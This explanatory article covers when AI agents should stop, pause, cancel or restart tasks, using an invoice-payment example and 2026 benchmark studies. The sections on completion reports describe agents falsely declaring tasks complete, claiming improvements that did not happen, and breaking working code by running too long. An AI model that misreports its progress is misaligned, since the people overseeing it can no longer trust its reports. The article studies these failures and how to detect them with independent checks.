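# How autonomous systems should stop, reset and restart their tasks

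## What can bring a task to an end?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a task, meaning a piece of work with an intended result, and chooses its own steps towards that result. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, delivery drones and programs that answer customer email. An ordinary program ends when it reaches its last instruction, but nobody writes out an autonomous system's steps beforehand, so it has no last instruction to reach. Its designers therefore have to supply a stop condition, which is a test that ends the task when it comes out true. "The floor is clean" and "the battery has fallen below 15%" are both stop conditions.

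Much of the recent research concerns agents that run on language models. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. A language model only turns text into more text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or moving money.

Suppose a company asks such an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices by Friday, with a fixed budget of $20 for model calls. The agent can open the invoices in a folder, compare them with the orders in the accounting system, send payments through the company's bank and record each payment. The $20 covers only the fees that the model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes, and it comes to 50 cents an invoice.

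### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents nearly the same one for agents that use its Claude models. For the invoice agent it would run like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, the task, a description of each tool and the record of earlier steps.
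2. The model produces its output. This may be plain text, a tool call (a request in a fixed format, such as "open invoice 17"), or both.
3. The harness checks whether its rules allow the call, and if they do, it runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the tool's result to the context.
5. If the output contained a tool call, the cycle begins again with the longer context. If it did not, the loop ends and the text goes to the user.

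Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files. In the third step, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth output reports the fix in a sentence and ends the loop because it contains no tool call.

The basic harness checks only whether a tool call is missing, not whether the tests passed. Bolin points out that the closing message may be a follow-up question, so "Which account should invoice 12 go to?" ends the loop just as "All 40 invoices are paid" does.

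The model decides which tool to use next, and it finishes the run by requesting no more tools. The harness allows or blocks each call and stops the run when it reaches its limit. In Anthropic's version, a developer can cap the number of steps or the dollars spent. A cap of two steps would have ended the test-fixing run just before the edit. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself, which can take a long time on a request as open as "improve this codebase". A run can slightly exceed the dollar cap because the price of a response is known only when the response arrives. The total can pass the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. The invoice agent, for example, might end up costing $20.15.

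A refused tool call does not end the loop. The model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's result, and typically tries another way or reports that it cannot go on. As a long run approaches the context's maximum size, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and specific instructions from early in the run, such as "by Friday", can get lost.

Developers can also have something other than the working model decide when a task is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a /goal command that lets the user set a stopping condition in advance. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to work, unless it has already used a set number of turns.

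### Grounds for ending a task

The most obvious reason to end a task is that the agent has met its goal, but whether it has can depend on how the goal is defined. In the invoice example, "paid" could mean that the bank accepted 40 payment orders or that 40 suppliers received their money, which may happen a day or more later.

A goal can also become impossible or unwanted, and formal theories of agency have rules for when to drop one. A supplier may have closed its bank account, or the bank's systems may be down until Monday. A colleague who did not know about the agent may have paid all 40 invoices by hand on Wednesday. These cases are harder for a harness to catch than a spent budget, because no counter reaches zero and someone or something has to notice the change. Often the problem affects only part of the task. If one supplier's account is closed, that is a reason to give up on one invoice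 and carry on with the other 39.

The budget may run out before the task is finished. If the agent has spent its $20 after 31 invoices, nine suppliers go unpaid although nothing was wrong with their invoices. The Friday deadline can also end the task. Although the company could add another $5 to the budget, it cannot add more time before Friday.

A task may also have to stop because continuing is dangerous. Suppose invoices from six suppliers all give the same new bank account number. That looks like fraud, and the agent should send no more payments until a person has looked. Or suppose the bank starts returning error messages for payments it has in fact made. Every retry might then pay a supplier twice. In both cases the goal is still wanted and achievable, and there is money left in the budget, but the next step is now more likely to cause harm.

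Finally, a person with authority over the task, such as a finance manager, may order the agent to end it. The manager need not give a reason, and the agent may see nothing wrong with its work.

Software that reports on tasks tends to group these grounds under a few labels. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which one agent hands a task to another, has four final states: completed, failed, canceled and rejected (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Google Cloud defines "rejected" as covering an agent that has found it "can't or won't proceed", which puts impossibility and refusal under one label. The protocol has no separate state for a spent budget. From "failed" alone, the finance manager can't tell whether to add money, correct an account number or leave the remaining invoices alone. Anthropic's harness, by contrast, has different endings for the step limit, the dollar limit, too many retries and an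 error during execution, and it separately records why the model last stopped writing.

### Stopping, pausing, cancelling, resetting, resuming and restarting

People use several of these words interchangeably in everyday speech. The table shows what each one means for the invoice agent on Wednesday afternoon, when it has paid 25 invoices and has 15 left.

| Term | What happens | The invoice agent |
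|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system takes no further steps on the task, for whatever reason | 25 invoices are paid, 15 are not, and nothing more happens |
| Pause | The system stops but keeps its place, so that it can go on later | It waits while the manager looks at an odd invoice |
| Cancel | Someone ends the task for good before it is complete | The manager withdraws the task; the agent records its latest payment and finishes |
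| Reset | The system returns to its initial state or an earlier one, and need not start running again | Its notes are as they were on Monday, but the 25 payments stand |
| Resume | The system continues from where it stopped | It goes on to invoice 26 |
| Restart | The system begins the task again from the beginning | It opens invoice 1, and has to discover that the company has already paid it |

Products use these words differently. Temporal's *Cancellation*, from the manual of a system that runs long business processes, distinguishes cancellation, which gives the process time to clean up, from termination, which kills it at once. The manual recommends termination only for a process that is stuck. A reset in Temporal does more than the reset in the table: it ends the current run and immediately starts a new one from a chosen earlier point, discarding all progress after that point. Oracle's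 *About Workflow Status* adds retry, which resumes a failed or timed-out process at the tasks that went wrong, whereas a restart goes back to the beginning. A completed process can be restarted but not retried, because it has no failed tasks to resume.

Whether a stopped task can continue depends on the kind of stop. In Agent2Agent, as Ghumare explains, a task waiting for information or a login counts as interrupted and can continue. A task in one of the four final states accepts no more messages, and a client that sends one gets an error. Anyone who wants the remaining 15 invoices paid after a cancellation must therefore create a new task and tell the agent about the 25 already paid.

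### Stopping too early and running too long

An agent can stop too early or too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on classifying agent failures, calls the first error "premature termination", in which the agent stops before its output meets the task's requirements. It calls the second a "termination miss", in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. The invoice agent makes the first error if it reports 40 payments after making 37. It makes the second if it has paid everyone by Wednesday noon and then spends the rest of its $20 rereading the accounts or, worse, pays someone again.

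Agents that fix software often keep working after the code is already fixed. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, gave agents real bug reports from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that scores each repair with tests the agent never sees. They saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each distinct version. The lag is the number of steps a run continues after the code first passes. On the main Python set, the median lag was 16 steps, or 35% of the run, with the model Qwen3-Coder, and 57 steps, or 60%, with Laguna-XS.2. Most of this extra work was harmless checking, but in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

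Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found the opposite error, stopping too early, in longer tasks. They studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours and a score for nearly every attempt. In 66% of the runs the agent itself chose to stop, at a median of 32% of its budget, and in 87% of those stops it claimed that the work was complete. The researchers compared the stopped runs with other runs of the same model on the same task that had scored within 5 points of them at the time of the stop and had kept working. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline.

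The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A SWE-bench repair either passes or fails, so the task has a definite end, though the agent cannot see when it has reached it. On AutoLab, the score can usually keep rising and the benchmark keeps the best attempt, so further work takes more time but cannot worsen the result. Paying invoices is more like a SWE-bench repair, because it has a definite end and extra steps can do damage.

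The errors trade off because an agent never observes directly that a task is done. It stops when the evidence, such as a passing test or a line in the accounts, seems strong enough. Requiring stronger evidence leaves fewer tasks unfinished but adds needless steps. In the figures from Cim and colleagues, an agent that submitted its first edit without checking would avoid most of the lag. But among the runs that eventually reached a correct repair, that first edit was wrong in 18% of cases for Qwen3-Coder on the main Python set, and in 62% for Seed-OSS on a harder set. Zheng and colleagues mention a benchmark, EdgeBench, whose harness doesn't let the agent stop, which makes sense where a higher score is always possible. The same rule would keep the invoice agent running after its fortieth payment, when it has no useful work left but can still access the bank.

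Better evidence can reduce both errors. The usual signals are unreliable. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) observes that a model can write DONE, or a checklist can read APPROVED, whatever the state of the work. In the invoice example, the agent would learn more from checking the bank's list of confirmed payments once than from rereading its notes for an hour.

### The halting problem and the step limit

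No program can tell beforehand, for programs in general, whether they will ever finish, which limits what can be checked about an agent before it runs. The result goes back to work that Alan Turing published in 1937. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, called it a piece of "folk-lore among programmers" and recalled that Turing had once explained the proof to him.

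No program can read the text of every other program and always determine correctly whether it will finish. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program G that runs H on G's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "it finishes", G goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "it runs forever", G stops at once. H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs finish. Agents add a practical difficulty, because an agent's next step depends on the model's output and the bank's replies, and neither is in the program's text.

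A step limit avoids the problem because it requires no prediction. The harness sets a counter to, say, 200, subtracts one on each pass through the loop and ends the run at zero, so there can be at most 200 passes, whatever the model writes. A dollar cap works the same way as long as every call costs something. If the cheapest call costs one cent, $20 buys at most 2,000 calls.

A step limit guarantees that a task will end only if two conditions hold. First, each pass through the loop must finish, so the harness also needs a time limit on every model call and every tool. Otherwise, a bank connection that never responds would freeze the agent at step 12 of 200. Second, nothing in the loop may bypass the step counter or set it back. In a mild example from Anthropic's documentation, if a new user message is waiting when the agent reaches its step limit, the harness starts on that message and the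 count restarts from zero, while the dollar total keeps adding up. The limit also doesn't guarantee an end if the model can influence it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools, and they do not accept that exit as a deterministic bound.

Designers put the unconditional stopping test last, after the more sophisticated ones. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) presents a system that revises an answer over several rounds and looks for signs that further revision is pointless. Its proof that the loop always ends relies on a final clause that no setting can switch off, not on those signs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that AI architectures should be built from the start to guarantee that every run reaches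 a final state in a finite number of steps.

A step limit guarantees only that the task will end. With a limit of 200, an invoice agent stops after step 200 even if that step sent a payment and step 201 would have recorded it.

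## Can an AI agent tell when its task is done?

Most software for building agents relies on the model to signal that a task is finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, read the documentation of 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, the decision to continue or stop depends on the model's output, such as a reply without a tool call, a call to a "finish" tool or an agreed word in the text. An agent built this way stops at the right moment only if the model can tell how far the task has progressed.

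An ordinary benchmark score can't show whether an agent can tell when its task is done. The invoice agent would score zero if it left invoices unpaid, if it paid them all but never stopped, or if it stopped and falsely reported that all 40 were paid. Several experiments in 2026 therefore scored the work and the report separately.

### Two scores for one task

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test in which a model acts inside a simulated house. At each step, the model receives one picture from its own viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, click on an object in the picture to act on it, or end the episode with a report. It has no map and isn't told whether an action worked, so if it tries to switch on a lamp, it has to judge from the next picture whether the lamp is lit. The report contains a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off", which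 a program compares with the simulator's hidden record of the house.

Each episode gets two scores, W and B. W is 1 if the house is in the required state when the episode ends. B is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also ended the episode with a report that matches the hidden state. Averaged over many episodes, W minus B is the share in which the agent had done the work but its report was wrong or missing.

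The two scores let the researchers tell four outcomes apart. If the task is to turn on a lamp, they are:

- **Missed execution:** the agent never gets the lamp on.
- **Post-attainment drift:** it turns the lamp on, then wanders about until its steps run out.
- **Unsupported commitment:** it reports success while the lamp is off.
- **Verified success:** the lamp is on and the agent reports it.

Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on the same 1,000 episodes, which covered eight kinds of task with limits of 5 to 40 steps. The commercial model Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its steps without filing a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept trying to move around.

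Other models reported too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 filed a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. W minus B was still only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, because it rarely reached the goal and so had few finished tasks to misreport. A small gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove that a model reports reliably.

Depending on the model, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. The model may have misread the scene, or it may report success simply to end the episode. Chen and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

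Correct reports came on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the agent first reached the goal. Cim and colleagues measured far longer lags in coding agents, but the comparison is skewed in favor of VIGIL's agents because VIGIL's episodes are short and its average excludes agents that reached the goal but never reported it.

Agents that keep bumping into furniture might run out of steps before they can report that a task is done. In a test of this explanation, models received feedback after each action on whether something had blocked their path or the object was out of reach, but not on whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported well, gained 13.9 points in W and 13.0 in B. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but its B rose by only 1.5 points and it still failed to report about as often. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but it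 more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its B rose by less than a point. Trouble with moving around explains some of the missing reports, but not most of them in the models that report worst.

All of this happened in one simulator that required a report. Chen and colleagues note that the report itself may bring out failures that a plain stop button would not.

### Reporting progress along the way

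An agent also needs to report its progress accurately during a long task, at least so that the harness doesn't end the task too soon. Wang and colleagues studied these reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, here with mobile phone problems. They added one instruction, which told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. The tag is NEEDS_INFO while the agent is gathering information, READY when it is about to act but has changed nothing yet, POST_OBS when something has changed but work remains, and COMPLETED when no work remains.

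A program finds the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system and reading the system's state. It does this before it looks at the agent's tag. If the benchmark's conditions for success hold, the true stage is COMPLETED. In the 20 tasks that should end with the customer being transferred to a human, the agent must also have made the transfer. The system's state is the same in the first two stages, so the program accepts either tag until the state changes.

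Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks almost never wrote the tag. The table shows how often five of the other seven named the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
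| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage because of its formatting. It put every reply inside a block of JSON, a notation for structured data, and the checking program did not accept tags there. GPT-5.6 Sol put about a third of its replies in JSON too.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually tagged the stage correctly before the work began but got it wrong more often than not once it was under way. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, and the rest marked the task complete too early. A harness that acted on these wrong tags would still continue in most cases, as it should mid-task, but the premature completion tags would make it stop with work left to do.

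GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes mid-task, but it described the task as unfinished in 70 of the 135 messages that it wrote after completion. Sixty of those 70 are less serious because the task could have seemed unfinished. It never reported completion in the 18 messages that followed a transfer to a human, perhaps because a transfer leaves the customer's problem unsolved, or in another 42 that came before the customer had written anything like "it works now". It reported completion in 65 of the remaining 75.

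Customers in these tasks carry out some of the steps on their own phones, so the agent may be unable to tell that a fix has worked until the customer confirms it. A person on a help desk would also wait for that confirmation. But the 42 cases also include any in which the agent's own action completed the task, where waiting is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues identified the confirmations by keywords and do not conclude that caution caused the pattern.

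The researchers can't choose when a report falls due in real conversations, so they built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks with the whole conversation fixed up to the point where the model must answer. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved, and the model should report that the task is unfinished. A model can fail by sending the notifications instead of reporting, by leaving out the tag, by writing a broken tag or by naming the wrong stage.

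Six of the seven models in the main comparison scored 29 to 89 points lower before completion than at completion. In most of the failures, the model left out the tags or made a tool call instead of reporting, rather than naming the wrong stage. The low scores are therefore less worrying as evidence about judgment, because a model that goes straight on to notify the participants is at least doing the next part of the job. Claude Opus 5, tested later, had a gap of only 6.8 points. The model was right at 98.8% of the finished checkpoints in StageIF but at only 63.6% of those in the phone tasks, so a model's reluctance to declare a task complete can depend heavily on the setting.

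Missing tags do matter if the harness relies on them. In a version of the scripted tasks that ran to the end, a harness that closed the session whenever a tag was missing completed 40.8% of the tasks. It cut off 22.7% of runs for a missing tag and only 1.6% for a false "completed". A harness that waited for the user after any reply without a tool call completed 53.8%, but 45.5% of its runs stalled because the agent handed control to a user who had nothing to add. Only the first harness gave the model instructions about tags, which may explain part of the 13-point difference.

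### Reporting completion while work remains

In another StageIF experiment, Wang and colleagues tested models on a two-step task after the first step had succeeded but before the second was done. In the altered version, the task was the same, but the model no longer had the tool for the second step, and a line in the last tool result assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies. The rate rose in every model, by between 9 and 88 percentage points. A follow-up with eight models tested the two changes separately, and each raised the rate.

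It is less clear whether these models were wrong about the task. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do. Suppose the finance manager withdraws the invoice agent's access to the bank after invoice 31 and tells it that a colleague will pay the rest. The agent has nothing left to do, but nine suppliers are still unpaid. If the agent reported "completed", a harness that relied on that report would close the task, and nobody would check whether the colleague paid them.

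In a separate test, the researchers asked six models directly what stage a task was in after the models had wrongly reported it complete. All 820 answers were again "completed". Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the conversation barely helped, as at most 0.6% of any model's answers were then correct. The same question worked much better when the tag was missing rather than wrong. In those cases 98% of the answers were right, though every task in that test was still at the information-gathering stage.

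An agent may also stop when the evidence available to it shows that work remains. τ²-bench has a mode without a customer, in which the agent ends the run by calling a tool named "done". In one run, the agent called "done" when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks in this mode, and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. A task can score zero for reasons other than a false claim of completion, so these figures are not rates of false completion.

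Advani (2026) looked for "false success" in a larger collection of runs from τ²-bench and AppWorld, another benchmark with a simulated environment. He uses the term for runs in which the agent confidently declares its task complete while the environment's state shows failure. According to Wang and colleagues, the false-success rates he found were about ten times lower in the one domain where an independent simulator could verify the state.

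### Agents that grade their own progress

Some tasks have no definite end, and the agent has to judge whether its latest change helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a small website and told it to increase signups. After each round of edits, a simulator the agent could not access calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups had stayed level or fallen in 56% of them.

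In one run, the agent's first three edits removed steps from the signup process and gave the landing page a clear button, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise above the button, an email field and a named testimonial. All three are standard marketing advice, and the agent claimed that each would help, but signups fell to 91. In the three runs where the loop kept every edit the agent approved of, signups peaked at an average of 95 and ended at 77.

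The agent made its claim before seeing the effect of an edit, so the claim was closer to a forecast than a report. Because the claim never varied, it was useless for deciding when to stop. Park and Choi present the work as a pilot, with one agent model and three runs in each condition, so the 56% is a rough figure for one task and is weak evidence about agents in general.

Another task had a clear end point, because the page had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of copy. The agent kept polishing after the page met all five. But the loop always ran for six rounds, so this does not show that the agent would have continued if it had been free to stop.

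### Failures in everyday computer use

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied eight blind people who used an agent for their own work on their Windows computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word and Excel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of the commands. The researchers later repeated the commands with four other models.

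The agent was supposed to write "done" when it had finished. GPT-5 completed 431 commands only in part, and 76 of these (17.6%) involved what the researchers call a termination failure. Across all five models, 19.1% of partly completed commands involved one. GPT-5's 76 cases make up about 6% of all the commands participants gave.

The category is also broad, covering stopping too early, continuing without any effect and repeating the same action. *Diagnosing with Insights* treats repetition as a separate failure, a "step loop". In one Excel session, the agent created the new sheet the user wanted but failed to write "done" and kept pressing the button, adding more sheets. A sighted user might notice the extra sheets as they appeared, but someone who relies on a screen reader would have to look for them. In a case the researchers counted separately, the agent chose PDF as the format for saving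 a document but never pressed the final Save button.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that agents lack the observations they need, and Park and Choi's study gives this some support. They had a separate, stronger model judge the edits. It was given the agent's summary of each change, the full files, a comparison with the current version of the site and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signup figures. Of the edits it accepted, 44% had lowered signups. On the task with five visible requirements, the same judge accepted no useless edits.

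But models also make mistakes about things in plain view. In one group of VIGIL tasks, the object is visible from the start and the agent only has to report its state, such as whether it is open or closed. InternVL had the object in view at the end of 86.4% of these episodes but answered correctly in 55.2%. In one episode, Doubao reported that a microwave was open while its closed door was in the picture. In StageIF, Wang and colleagues put the true stage into the text the model read, but this closed at most about a sixth of the gap between unfinished and finished tasks.

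The reporting format causes part of the trouble, as GPT-6 Astra's wrapper shows. In VIGIL, the small robotics model RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 0% on the open-or-closed tasks because it only ever reported "success" or "fail". Chen and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if every episode had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, so much of its problem was failing to report. The score would have fallen for eight of the ten models they examined this way.

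Models can tag their replies when required to. In StageIF, nine models marked their final reply correctly 99% of the time when that was all they had to mark. When they had to name the stage throughout the task, they were correct 98% of the time at the end and 44% of the time before it. Models may also answer more accurately when the question is simpler. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bishop and colleagues in which an agent operating a user interface estimated its progress at every step. On 40 tasks, its estimates of whether the task was complete agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time.

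Training is the hardest explanation to assess, because none of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in training. The closest comparison in VIGIL is between two variants of Qwen3-VL-32B. The one that reasons before answering reached the goal less often than the standard one (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher B (26.4% against 18.9%). In StageIF, switching reasoning on changed four models' scores by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, too little to close gaps of 52 to 88 points. The four GPT models in the table, listed in order of release, got steadily better in mid-task and worse after completion. However, they also ran with different reasoning settings, and Wang and colleagues do not attribute the trend to training.

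The older results are limited evidence about current models because they come from earlier ones. Kodandaram and colleagues used GPT-5, and the newest models in VIGIL's main comparison were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, though they ran Claude Opus 5 on 106 of the 114 phone tasks. They also tried Claude Fable 5.1 on eight tasks, where it named the mid-task stage correctly 78% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

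## What should check a claim that a task is complete?

Agents' own reports that a task is done are unreliable, but something has to end the run. A harness can accept the agent's report, prompt the agent to recheck its work, have a second model check it, or test the result with an ordinary program. These options differ in the resources they use and the mistakes they miss.

### The signals that frameworks use

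Wang and colleagues chose their 17 frameworks to cover the main products, not at random. The table sorts the frameworks by what ends a normal run.

| What ends the run | Number | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A reply with no tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a finishing tool | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
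| An agreed phrase in the text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, of a kind the documentation leaves open | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own code | 3 | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Unclear from the documentation | 1 | CrewAI |

Calling a finishing tool is a clearer signal than making no tool call, because an agent that is only asking a question won't call it. But the model still decides when to call the tool, and it need not provide any evidence. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent. The code has a separate STUCK status, but a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as having completed the task. Even a question to the user would therefore count as a finished task.

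The three frameworks whose own code stops the run don't necessarily check the work either. The rule recorded for Semantic Kernel is a cap on the number of rounds, five by default. LlamaIndex and Dify stop when a developer's workflow reaches a stopping event or condition, so the quality of the check depends on what the developer wrote for that task. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released a harness in August 2026 whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

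A harness can also treat stopping and completion as separate decisions. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking what agents do on devices, has the rule "Stopping grants no completion authority". An agent may claim completion only if current evidence covers every goal, no obligation is outstanding, and nothing still in progress could undo the result. For example, an agent could not claim completion if the bank had accepted a payment order but not yet processed it.

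### Asking a model to check

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checks with independent critics. Seven coding models worked on selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In eight of the harness designs, the harness stepped in when the agent tried to finish, or shortly before, and either told it to recheck its work or rejected its claim that the task was complete. In four others, a cheaper model started with a fresh context, ran its own tests on the files, which it had no permission to change, and sent its findings to the agent.

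The self-checks changed average accuracy by +0.7 to +6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to +6.2 points on SWE-bench. The designs that rejected the claim cost roughly 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as running without a check. The independent critics added 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench, and cost at most 1.25 times as much.

In one run, an agent wrote a search pattern for a log file, tested it and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. A self-check can also cause a failure. When the harness prompted one agent to recheck a website deployment, the agent published test content, left it there and failed a task that it had passed without the recheck. The invoice agent might similarly send a supplier one cent to test the bank connection.

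The best critic raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench only from 55.1% to 64.6%, so over a third of attempts still failed. With one of the weaker critic designs, further rounds of review raised accuracy slightly, from 62.7% after one round to 66.1% after four.

Critics miss some failures because they accept the agent's claims. Advani found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) that model judges treat confident wording as evidence of completion. The completion check in *StateAct* (2026) therefore hides the agent's messages, plan and reasons from the second model. That model sees only the original instruction and the machine itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Whether hiding the history helps may depend on the task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, critics that saw the agent's full history did better on Terminal-Bench but worse on visual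 tasks such as building a playable game.

Judges also make mistakes unrelated to the agent's wording. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists failed runs that judges passed because a screen looked like the right one, because the agent had done part of the task, or because the judge overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". It found no consistent tendency for judges to favor agents from their own model family. With a simple judging method, GPT-5-mini passed 37.5% of failed runs by agents from its own family and 10.7% of those by other agents, but this bias was not clear across all six methods. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was stricter with its own family.

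A checker should also not change the work it checks. If it repaired a faulty result and then approved it, nobody would have checked the repair. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) raises this objection to explain why its checker is read-only.

### Testing the resulting state

When a task's result is a state that a program can read, a program usually checks it more accurately than a model does. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of checker with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the applications' exact state agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a model judge that read the agent's record agreed on 95.

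A test that the agent cannot interfere with should check whether a task is complete. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski et al. (2026) count a task as complete only once the live state of the underlying service, which they observe from outside the agent's session, passes a test set in advance. The test has a deadline, and a missed deadline stays on record, along with whether the agent or the service was at fault. For the invoices, a separate program with its own read-only login could fetch the bank's list of confirmed payments at five o'clock on Friday. If the bank had been down all afternoon, the missed deadline would not be recorded as the agent's fault.

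A check of only the end state can miss a bad procedure. The invoice agent might pay all 40 suppliers the right amounts without ever comparing the invoices with the orders. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rescored agents' work on retail tasks, counting a success only if the procedure was also acceptable. GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. A model did much of this scoring, but people who reviewed all 131 successes it rejected agreed with it in 92–95% of cases.

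### Evidence-Carrying Termination

A program can also check a figure that nobody knows in advance, by testing whether the agent's evidence supports it. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu proposes a method for this called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent may end a task as complete only if it submits a certificate that ties every required claim to recorded evidence. An ordinary program with no language model checks the certificate.

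Suppose the agent has to report how much the company still owes on invoice 17, a $1,200 bill from a supplier called Hadley Paper.

1. **Trusted requirements.** Before the run, the company writes down what the agent must report and how. The amount owed is the invoice total minus the payment. It must rest on two records, one from the accounts and one from the bank, both about Hadley Paper and both dated this week, and it must be exact to the cent. The agent cannot write these requirements.
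2. **Evidence ledger.** Whenever the agent uses a tool, a piece of software called the adapter files a receipt. It notes the tool, whether the call succeeded, the value that came back, and the supplier and date concerned. Receipt 31 holds the invoice total of $1,200, and receipt 34 holds a bank payment of $1,200.
3. **Certificate.** The agent claims that the amount owed is $0, cites receipts 31 and 34, and names the operation "difference". It adds two digests, which are short codes computed from the task description and from the ledger. A digest changes if anyone alters the data behind it.
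4. **Binding and coverage.** The checking program confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required claim is missing.
5. **Evidence and scope.** It confirms that both receipts exist, that both calls succeeded, and that the supplier and dates match. A payment to another supplier fails here. So does a bank reply that arrived normally but contained an error message.
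6. **Replay.** It confirms that the requirements allow subtraction and repeats the sum. If the agent had swapped two digits and paid $1,020, the replay would give $180, which contradicts the claim of $0.

The program returns COMPLETE only if every check passes. Otherwise it returns CONTINUE with a code for the reason, such as a wrong supplier, and the agent can go back to work.

The requirements Liu describes specify which values to report but set no targets for them. An agent that paid $1,020 and truthfully claimed that $180 was still owed would therefore pass. For a payment task, the company would need a further rule that the amount owed must be zero.

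Liu's first test used saved records of runs on 36 invented data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each task had one sound record and eight with a planted fault, such as a missing claim or evidence about the wrong entity. ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty records. The main comparator, a completion check from an existing agent program, accepted 252 and declared the other 36 stuck. Neither rejected any of the 36 sound records.

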